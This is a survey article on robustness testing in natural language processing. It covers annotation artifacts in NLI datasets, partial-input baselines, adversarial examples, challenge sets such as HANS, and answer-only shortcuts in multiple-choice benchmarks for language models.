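# Robustness testing in natural language processing: artifacts, challenge sets, contrast sets and behavioral tests

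## The tasks, the datasets and what a high score was taken to show

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to work with human language. Robustness testing in NLP means checking whether such a system still answers correctly when its inputs differ in a chosen way from those used to train and score it. The practice grew quickly between about 2017 and 2021, when systems had begun to match people on the field's standard tests but still made mistakes that hardly any reader would make.

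### Three tasks

Most of this work uses three tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and leaves open whether "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the task is attractive because it requires little beyond understanding what the sentences mean.

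The second task is reading comprehension, usually on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). The system gets a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, and must pick out the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation is water vapor that condenses and "falls under gravity". The answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

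Sentiment classification is the simplest of the three. The system labels a sentence, typically from a film review, as positive or negative. For example, "The jokes land and the cast is a delight" is positive.

### How crowd workers wrote the data

Before 2015, NLI datasets with reliable labels held at most a few thousand training examples, too few for a neural network. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) paid people to write new examples. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. (The sentences about dogs above come from the workers' instructions.) Each sentence was labeled according to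 the instruction it was written for, and the three labels were equally common.

The result was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more workers read the pair and chose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct. Individual workers agreed with the gold label 89 percent of the time, which is a rough estimate of human accuracy on the task.

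Photo captions describe concrete scenes, so SNLI has little about time, belief or obligation. Within two years, the best systems were also only a few points short of human accuracy on it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five, and the "mismatched" test set on the other five. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both corpora to evaluate large language models.

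For SQuAD, workers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. They had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. They were asked to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying from the paragraph. The workers produced 107,785 questions.

For all three datasets, then, paid writers produced many short texts quickly from a fixed prompt. People working this way fall into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, later found that the NLI writers' habits had left clues to the label in the hypothesis alone.

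### What the scores measure

For NLI and sentiment the usual score is accuracy, the share of test examples that a system gets right. SQuAD answers are stretches of text, and two careful readers often highlight slightly different stretches, so Rajpurkar and colleagues used two measures. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the recorded answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the recorded answer, and R the share of words in the recorded answer that the system's answer contains. Then

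F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the recorded answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, because articles do not count. F1 is therefore about 0.67, while the exact match score is zero. For each question, the scorer takes the highest F1 over the recorded answers, then averages these scores over all questions.

To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as a prediction and scored it against the others. The F1 was 86.8, and most of the shortfall came from disagreements like the monsoon one rather than from misreading. The human score therefore partly measures how far workers agree on where a phrase ends. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn that convention, which a worker mostly can't do from a page of instructions. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress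 Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, called comparisons of this kind arguably unfair for much the same reason.

Researchers compute the scores on a held-out test set, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. This guards well against rewarding memorization. The first SQuAD system, a logistic regression model (a simple statistical classifier), reached an F1 of 91.7 on its own training questions and 51.0 on new ones, so the training score alone would have been badly misleading.

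### Leaderboards and pretrained models

From 2018, much of the field's competition took place on GLUE, a collection of nine sentence-understanding tasks that includes MultiNLI and a sentiment task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) kept some of the test labels private. Entrants ran their systems on the test inputs and uploaded the answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average that determined the system's place in a public ranking.

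Most of the systems that rose in this ranking were trained in two stages, a method that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) did much to establish. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network is trained on a large body of ordinary text (for BERT, 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia). The training program picks 15 percent of the words or word pieces at random and hides most of them, and the network learns to predict the originals from the context on both sides, so no one has to label the text. The second stage, fine-tuning, adds a small output layer and continues training all of the network's parameters on the labeled examples of a single task. Fine-tuning takes an hour or less on suitable hardware, so one pretrained model can be adapted to many tasks.

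The gains were large. BERT reached 86.7 percent on matched MultiNLI, about two points below the rate at which single annotators agree with the gold label. On SQuAD, an ensemble of seven BERT models reached an F1 of 93.2, compared with the human score of 91.2 on the leaderboard at the time. The average score on GLUE rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, when *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put non-expert human performance at 87.1. Systems soon passed that level too, and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) offered a harder replacement. By early 2021, the best system on SuperGLUE scored 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The same report warned that a system with a higher average than people does not necessarily beat them on every task in the suite.

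Potts's teaching slides, *Analysis methods in NLP*, give the usual interpretation of such test scores, as estimates of "the system's capacity to generalize". This interpretation is sound if "generalize" means generalizing to more examples from the same source, but it misleads when people take it to mean generalizing to the task as a whole.

### Why a held-out test misses a shared pattern

A random split puts any regularity in the dataset into both the training set and the test set. Linzen's example is the word "not". A worker who has to contradict "the man is sleeping" can write "the man is not sleeping", whereas a worker who has to write a sentence that follows from the premise seldom needs a negation. Hypotheses that contain "not" therefore tend to have the label "contradiction".

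Suppose 80 percent of the pairs with "not" in the hypothesis are contradictions. Because the split is random, the rule "if you see *not*, answer contradiction" is right on about 80 percent of those pairs in both the training set and the test set. A model will tend to learn this rule in training, and using it will raise the model's test score. A bigger test set would not help, since it would only estimate the same 80 percent more precisely. But the rule does not hold in English generally. For example, "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

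The mismatched test set of MultiNLI offers a partial check on whether a change of genre exposes such rules. The strongest system that Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI alone scored 72.3 percent on matched genres and 72.1 on mismatched ones. BERT scored 86.7 and 85.9. These small gaps are some evidence of general skill, but only the source of the premises had changed. The hypotheses for all ten genres came from one pool of 387 workers under nearly the same instructions, so the same writing habits presumably appear in both test sets.

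*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes robust accuracy from held-out accuracy. Let a system f learn from pairs (x, y) of inputs and gold labels drawn from a distribution D. Held-out accuracy estimates how often f(x) = y for new pairs from D, while robust accuracy is how often f(x′) = y′ for pairs (x′, y′) from some other distribution D′. Robust accuracy therefore depends on D′, and robustness tests differ mainly in how their makers choose it.

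### Adversarial examples, in images and in text

One way of choosing D′ came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly visible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that recognizes a panda but gives a wrong answer for a second picture that people can't tell from the first. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a method for making such pictures that requires little computation. It computes how the network's error J changes with each pixel of the input x, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the error: η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ). Each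 change is negligible, but an image has so many pixels that the effects add up. With a larger ε, one network misread 89.4 percent of altered handwritten digits, which people could still read. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a "Potemkin village", convincing only on naturally occurring data.

The method used on images does not carry over directly to language. Pixel values can change by amounts too small to see, so an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Words are discrete and cannot be changed by such small amounts. A reader can see any substitution, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) brought the idea to SQuAD by adding distracting sentences to paragraphs, and observed that most edits to a sentence change its meaning.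 A tester who edits text therefore has to establish what the right answer is after the edit.

A system can fail in two opposite ways. It is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning has not changed. A sentiment classifier that labels "a wonderful film" positive and "a wonderfull film" negative is oversensitive, as is the network that no longer recognizes the panda. A system is overstable if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed. Jia and Liang illustrate this with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". The sentences share most of their words but concern different people and years. An overstable system treats them as the same and might use the second as evidence of where Tesla went.

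A model can pass a test for one fault and still have the other. A classifier that labeled every review "positive" would never be oversensitive, so it would pass any test made only of edits that preserve the label. It would fail when an edit turned a favorable review into a hostile one. Wang, Wang and Yang therefore treat label-preserving and label-changing tests as complementary.

### Forerunners

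Careful editing and purpose-built tests both predate 2017. Linguists have long worked with minimal pairs, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", which differ in one element, so that any difference in how speakers judge them must come from that element. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) recounts that engineers were using test suites to evaluate machine translation by 1990. GLUE itself came with 1,100 diagnostic examples that its makers had produced by small edits. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second does not entail the first. Linzen noted with some regret that such fine-grained results never attracted as much attention as the headline average.

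The closest ancestor is the Winograd schema challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A schema is a pair of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The question is what "it" refers to, and changing that one word changes the answer. The test presents one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. A rule that ignores the changed word, such as "choose the nearer noun", gives the same answer for both sentences and is therefore right exactly half the time.

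Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, also excluded pairs that word associations could settle. In one such pair, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other. Only women can be pregnant and only pills carcinogenic, so a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. Excluding such pairs meant, in effect, searching by hand for the kind of giveaway that researchers later found in SNLI. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed only about three schemas an hour. It also quotes a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding. No system did much better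 than chance at a 2016 competition, but by 2019 several had passed 90 percent.

The main works of the period, by the year in which each first appeared:

- 2017: Jia and Liang; Belinkov and Bisk; Ebrahimi and colleagues
- 2018: Gururangan and colleagues; Poliak and colleagues; Alzantot and colleagues; Glockner and colleagues; Naik and colleagues
- 2019: McCoy and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Jin and colleagues; Jia and colleagues; Kaushik and colleagues; Nie and colleagues
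- 2020: Bartolo and colleagues; Gardner and colleagues; Ribeiro and colleagues
- 2021: Wu and colleagues; Kiela and colleagues; Gardner and colleagues

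## Tests that hide part of the input

Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" is true of a photo without knowing something about the photo. Likewise, the hypothesis alone should not determine the label in NLI. If a classifier given only the hypothesis, called a partial-input baseline, still predicts the gold label far more often than chance, the wording of the hypotheses must contain clues to the label.

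Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model on the shortened training set, and scores it on the shortened test set. The new model is essential because one trained on full pairs might fail on hypotheses alone only for lack of exposure to such inputs, while one trained on hypotheses alone can learn whatever regularities they contain. Testers usually compare the new model's score with the majority-class baseline, which is the score from giving every example the most common label.

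### Clues in the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues hid the premises of SNLI and MultiNLI from fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI hypotheses correctly, against a majority-class baseline of 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9 percent on the matched genres and 52.3 percent on the mismatched ones, against a baseline of about 35 percent. The clues in the hypotheses are therefore almost as useful in new genres, which supports the suspicion that the writers of both test sets had the same habits.

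To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. Dividing both by p(word) gives an equivalent form that is easier to read, log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. Suppose 80 percent of a word's occurrences are in contradictions, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. The ratio is 0.8 / (1/3) = 2.4, and its natural logarithm is about 0.88. With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly over them scores zero, and the maximum score is log 3, or about 1.10.

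A word that occurs only five times, always in contradictions, would reach that maximum by luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to each word's count under each of the three labels. The rare word then has 105 of its 305 counts in contradictions and scores about 0.03. A word with 8,000 of its 10,000 occurrences in contradictions scores 0.86, almost the same as before.

The resulting lists show how the workers wrote. For contradictions they used negations such as "nobody" and "no", or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailments the workers replaced specific words with generic ones ("instrument" for "guitar") and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses they added plausible details, often as an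 adjective or a purpose clause. For example, one hypothesis said that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing so "to help provide for her family". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Among entailed hypotheses, 8.8 percent contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others.

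The classifier reaches 67 percent by combining many small clues. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2 percent of contradictions, so deleting a handful of words from the dataset would not help much.

### Easy and hard examples

To test whether systems that see both sentences rely on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They scored three leading NLI systems on both parts. The best, a neural network called DIIN, scored 86.5 percent on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4 on the easy part and 72.7 on the hard part. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 77.0, 87.6 and 64.1.

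Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. The gap of about 20 points fits that conclusion, but the hard score suggests that the systems don't rely on artifacts alone. The hard part contains only examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a system that followed only the same clues would also score zero. DIIN got nearly three quarters of these examples right, so it must have used the premise for many of them. Some easy examples may also be easy for good reasons, since "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because dogs really are animals.

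For the same reason, removing the easy examples is a poor fix, because a model trained on the rest would miss ordinary inferences of this kind. Filtering can also create new clues. If a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and predicts those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues across labels instead.

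### Other datasets and tasks

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets, and their hypothesis-only model beat the majority-class baseline on six. Relative to the baseline, the largest gains were on SNLI (from 34 to 69 percent) and MultiNLI (from 35 to about 55), the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. For the other eight, researchers had paired or generated the sentences in other ways, and on four of these the model did no better than the baseline. One of the four consists of pronoun puzzles much like Winograd schemas. Each premise comes with two hypotheses, one for each possible referent of the pronoun, and the model scored 49.95 percent.

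The remaining datasets had quite different kinds of clues. In one, a program had made hypotheses by replacing a word in the premise. Bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences labeled "not entailed", such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues inspected hypotheses that their model had labeled correctly and found that 88 percent of those labeled "entailed" were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those labeled "not entailed". The model could apparently do well by detecting bad grammar.

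Another dataset covers the properties of things that a sentence mentions, such as whether they were sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6 percent on it, above the best published result for any system (80.6 percent). But a reader also knows without any context that experts are sentient and that a campaign is not. Poliak and colleagues were reluctant to call this an error in the data, because the model may be using knowledge of the world rather than a quirk of the dataset.

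Reading comprehension tests have two parts that can be hidden, the question and the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced one or the other with random material and retrained existing models. One of their datasets gives 20 sentences from a children's book, followed by a 21st with a word missing. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7 percent without the first 20 sentences and 52.5 percent with them. SQuAD was much harder to answer from one part alone. A model that scored an F1 of 79.1 on the intact data scored 4.0 from the questions and 14.8 from the paragraphs. Kaushik and Lipton urged anyone publishing a dataset or model to report such baselines, and suspected that reviewers were more likely to accept dataset papers that left out unflattering ones.

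### An argument test without its clues

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) uses a task in which each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are statements that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that nobody has to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all of them do.

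The best of 20 BERT runs chose the right warrant 77 percent of the time, only three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao found this hard to believe, since the items require knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the 1,210 training examples do not provide.

Niven and Kao measured how useful a clue is by its coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of items in which the clue occurs in one warrant but not in the other. Productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the clue is correct. For the word "not", coverage is 64 percent and productivity is 61 percent. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would therefore be right about 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57 percent of the time. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, its best run reached 71 percent, so it must have found many other clues.

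That left six points. Showing BERT the reason along with the warrants added four points, and showing it the claim along with the warrants added two. Niven and Kao concluded that clues account for the entire score of 77 percent. This sum is not rigorous, because it adds differences between the best of many runs, and such gains need not be additive.

Their second experiment is much more convincing. They added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google", and for the negated claim that warrant is wrong. Every warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so any rule that considers only the warrants scores exactly 50 percent. BERT averaged 50 percent, and its best run scored 53 percent.

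This is direct evidence about the model that sees the full input, whereas hiding part of the input only shows what a different model can do with the rest. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That seems right for BERT fine-tuned on this dataset, which had few examples and contained clues that predicted the answers. It does not rule out that BERT could learn the task from better data.

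### What the scores leave open

A low partial-input score does not prove that a dataset is clean. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by planting clues in SNLI that no single part reveals. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the combination determined the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
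| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so it doesn't predict the label on its own. A model given both words can label every example correctly without using the rest of the input.

Feng and colleagues also found a natural example. A BERT model that saw only SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1 percent. When they added the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6 percent, solving about 15 percent of the examples that had been hard. Adding the word "camera" changed the model's prediction for "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction. In the training data, children whose captions mention a camera tend to be smiling at it. That correlation is not a valid reason for the label, and neither a hypothesis-only nor a premise-only model could have exposed it. SQuAD's good result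 therefore does not rule out similar artifacts.

A high partial-input score also doesn't prove that a model with the full input uses the clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. They chose examples that a simpler model could get right, in most cases from one part alone, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox through a green field, and in the new one she rides it across the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the same answer in both cases.

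There were 600 edited examples, half of them from SNLI. For five of the six possible label changes in SNLI, RoBERTa labeled between 76 and 90 percent of the edited examples correctly, but for the change from neutral to entailment it managed only 42 percent. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, which omits this exception. Still, the model clearly used the premise most of the time.

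The finding may not hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that handmade edits limit the scale of such a study, and reports that models trained on full inputs sometimes rely on clues in only part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset. A partial-input baseline therefore shows that a shortcut is available, but only a test that changes the rest of the input can show whether a given model uses it.

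### When language models write the data

Researchers now often have language models write data instead of paying people. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They trained BERT on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 96 percent on GPT-4's, 91 on Llama's and 86 on Mistral's, compared with 72 on human-written ones.

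The models' hypotheses showed patterns similar to the workers' but were more repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. A classifier trained only on the human hypotheses did better on GPT-4's (88 percent) than on new human ones (72 percent). All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write with more variety. But a single model that answers the same prompt tens of thousands of times tends to repeat itself, whereas the habits of many workers at least partly differ.

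### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Many benchmarks for large language models consist of multiple-choice questions, so the natural test is to show the choices and hide the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four open models and three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a short description continues). They put 5 to 25 solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models on the task. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the majority-class baseline, by as much as 33 points.

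Models that had memorized the test word for word should have been able to name the right letter even when all four choices were identical or blank. They mostly could not, which is evidence against that kind of memorization. On ARC and MMLU, the models usually did worse when they judged each choice separately than when they saw all four, so they were apparently comparing the choices. For example, if three answers are odd numbers and one is even, the even one stands out.

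A third possibility is that a model infers the original question from the choices. Balepur and colleagues had the models write a question to fit the choices and then answer it, which was about as accurate as answering directly. They examined 43 ARC items for which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and then chosen the correct answer. In 42 percent of them, the invented question meant the same as the real one.

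Newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions from the choices alone. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Without the question, every reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before answering) beat every non-reasoning model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance.

#### A flaw in the test

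On one reading, these results show that the benchmarks are defective. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue that multiple choice tests the wrong skill. Users want a model to produce a correct answer, while the test only requires it to tell a correct answer from a few wrong ones. To measure how far apart the right and wrong choices are, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the choices alone. Some results, with two from prompted models for comparison:

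| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy from choices alone (%) | Chance (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Llama 2 70B, prompted | 58.5 | 25 | Balepur and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 87 | 25 | Chandak and colleagues |
| GoldenSwag | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 93 | 25 | Chandak and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 83 | 50 | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMLU | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 39 | 25 | Chandak and colleagues |
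| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, prompted | 23 | 10 | Chandak and colleagues |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 41 | 10 | Chandak and colleagues |

Three of these benchmarks are attempts to fix earlier ones. TruthfulQA v2 offers only one wrong answer per question, because solvers could often answer the original questions by picking the odd one out. The small model still got 83 percent right. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, but its choices are easier to tell apart than HellaSwag's. MMLU-Pro has ten choices per question instead of MMLU's four, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones, which seems to have introduced new clues.

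As a remedy, Chandak and colleagues propose withholding the choices and having a second language model compare the first model's free-form answer with the recorded one. On a set of mathematics problems, they measured how well each method agreed with a strict check of the answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26 and their method scored 0.97, even with a very small model doing the comparison.

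In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave medical exam questions to 14 current models, and average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent when they withheld the answer choices. Shortcuts don't explain the whole drop, because people also find it harder to recall a diagnosis than to recognize one.

#### Inferring the missing question

The other reading is that a model shows real knowledge when it works out the missing question and answers it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer choices, and GPT-5 scored 55.7 percent on ARC. They also classified 180 samples of written reasoning from three of the models. Some samples used shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed at the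 question. When they guessed at the question, the guess matched the real one 83 percent of the time if the answer was right and 9 percent if it was wrong. Written reasoning need not reflect how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed several standard checks.

To measure this distinction, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if models answer it correctly from the choices alone and fail to guess what it asked. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models could answer 83 percent of the questions from the choices, but only 6 percent counted as having shortcuts. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

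The second reading is persuasive for the school science questions, but the TruthfulQA figure is less reassuring than it looks. Balepur and colleagues found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's questions online in the same audit, so a model that guesses the question may be remembering it. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat the ability to reconstruct a question from its choices as a rough sign of memorization. Their strongest models could do this for about one medical question in four, although accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct.

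## Challenge sets aimed at one suspected weakness

A challenge set tests a model, whereas a partial-input baseline tests a dataset. Its builder starts with a guess about a shortcut the model may be using, for example that an NLI model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The builder then writes examples for which that rule gives the wrong answer. For instance, the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though the two sentences contain the same words.

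A model might also get an item wrong because it has never seen one of the words, because the sentence is so odd that people would struggle with it too, or because the recorded answer is a mistake. Careful builders therefore use words that are common in the training data and have people answer the same items. They also include examples for which the shortcut gives the right answer, because otherwise a model could pass by answering "not entailed" every time.

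Most benchmarks sample ordinary text, so a rare construction hardly affects the score. A challenge set can consist entirely of examples of that construction. Belinkov and Glass found that handmade sets usually have a few hundred examples, while programs have generated sets of more than a million. Templates give the builder more control over the vocabulary but produce less natural sentences.

### Three early sets

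For *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) wrote 108 short English sentences whose closest French translations have a different structure. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the subject and object exchanged. Three native French speakers answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored any other errors. Almost all the words occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so rare vocabulary could not explain any failures.

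The results differed considerably from those of BLEU, the usual automatic score, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Two systems of an older type that assembles translations from stored phrases were 2.3 BLEU points apart but handled 31 and 32 percent of the challenge sentences. A neural system scored only 0.4 BLEU points above the better of them but handled 53 percent. Google's production system handled 68 percent, but none of the systems got any of the "misses" sentences right. The scores for individual constructions are rough because there were so few sentences of each kind, often just three.

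*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) takes premises from the SNLI training set and replaces one word or short phrase to make each hypothesis. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gives an entailment, and replacing "a saxophone" with "an electric guitar" gives a contradiction. The replacement words all occur in SNLI, and crowd workers checked the resulting 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy is higher on these pairs than on SNLI (94.1 percent against 87.7), but three neural systems that scored 85 to 88 percent on the SNLI test set scored only 52 to 66 percent on the new pairs.

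One of these systems, ESIM, was right 40 percent of the time when the two exchanged words had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in training. Its accuracy rose to 71 percent with one to four such training examples and to 98.5 percent with a hundred or more. It seems to have learned pair by pair which words exclude each other. It did well on colors, which are common in photo captions, but was right only 3 percent of the time on planets, which are uncommon in captions.

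The set has a serious flaw as a general test, because 7,164 of its pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87 percent and beat every system that Glockner and colleagues tried, including one that looked up the words in a lexical database, so they advise against using the set as a main evaluation. The low scores are still informative, because the neural systems answered "contradiction" too rarely. These systems labeled 86 to almost 100 percent of the synonym pairs correctly, probably because the two sentences were nearly identical and not because the systems had learned the synonyms.

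Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, chose their targets by reading the mistakes of a leading MultiNLI model. They attributed 29 percent of the mistakes to misleadingly high or low word overlap and 13 percent to words such as "not". They then wrote programs to generate large "stress tests" for six kinds of error. Three of the tests add a statement that is always true and so cannot change the correct answer. One adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, another adds "and false is not true" there instead, and the third adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The other three cover antonyms, numbers and spelling errors.

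The leading model scored 74.2 percent on ordinary MultiNLI examples. Its score fell to 47.2 percent when the hypothesis included "and true is true" and to 39.5 percent when it included "and false is not true". The model scored 21.2 percent on examples testing numbers and 15.1 percent on examples testing antonyms, both well below the 33 percent expected from guessing.

The "and false is not true" test was meant to show that the word "not" pushes models toward answering "contradiction". But Naik and colleagues found no increase in wrong "contradiction" answers. The models instead wrongly answered "neutral" more often, apparently because the added words reduced the overlap between the sentences. The low score alone would have seemed to confirm the original guess.

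### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, designed a set that makes this kind of misreading less likely. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it in this table:

| Shortcut | When it answers "entailment" | Premise and hypothesis for which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
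| Subsequence | The hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

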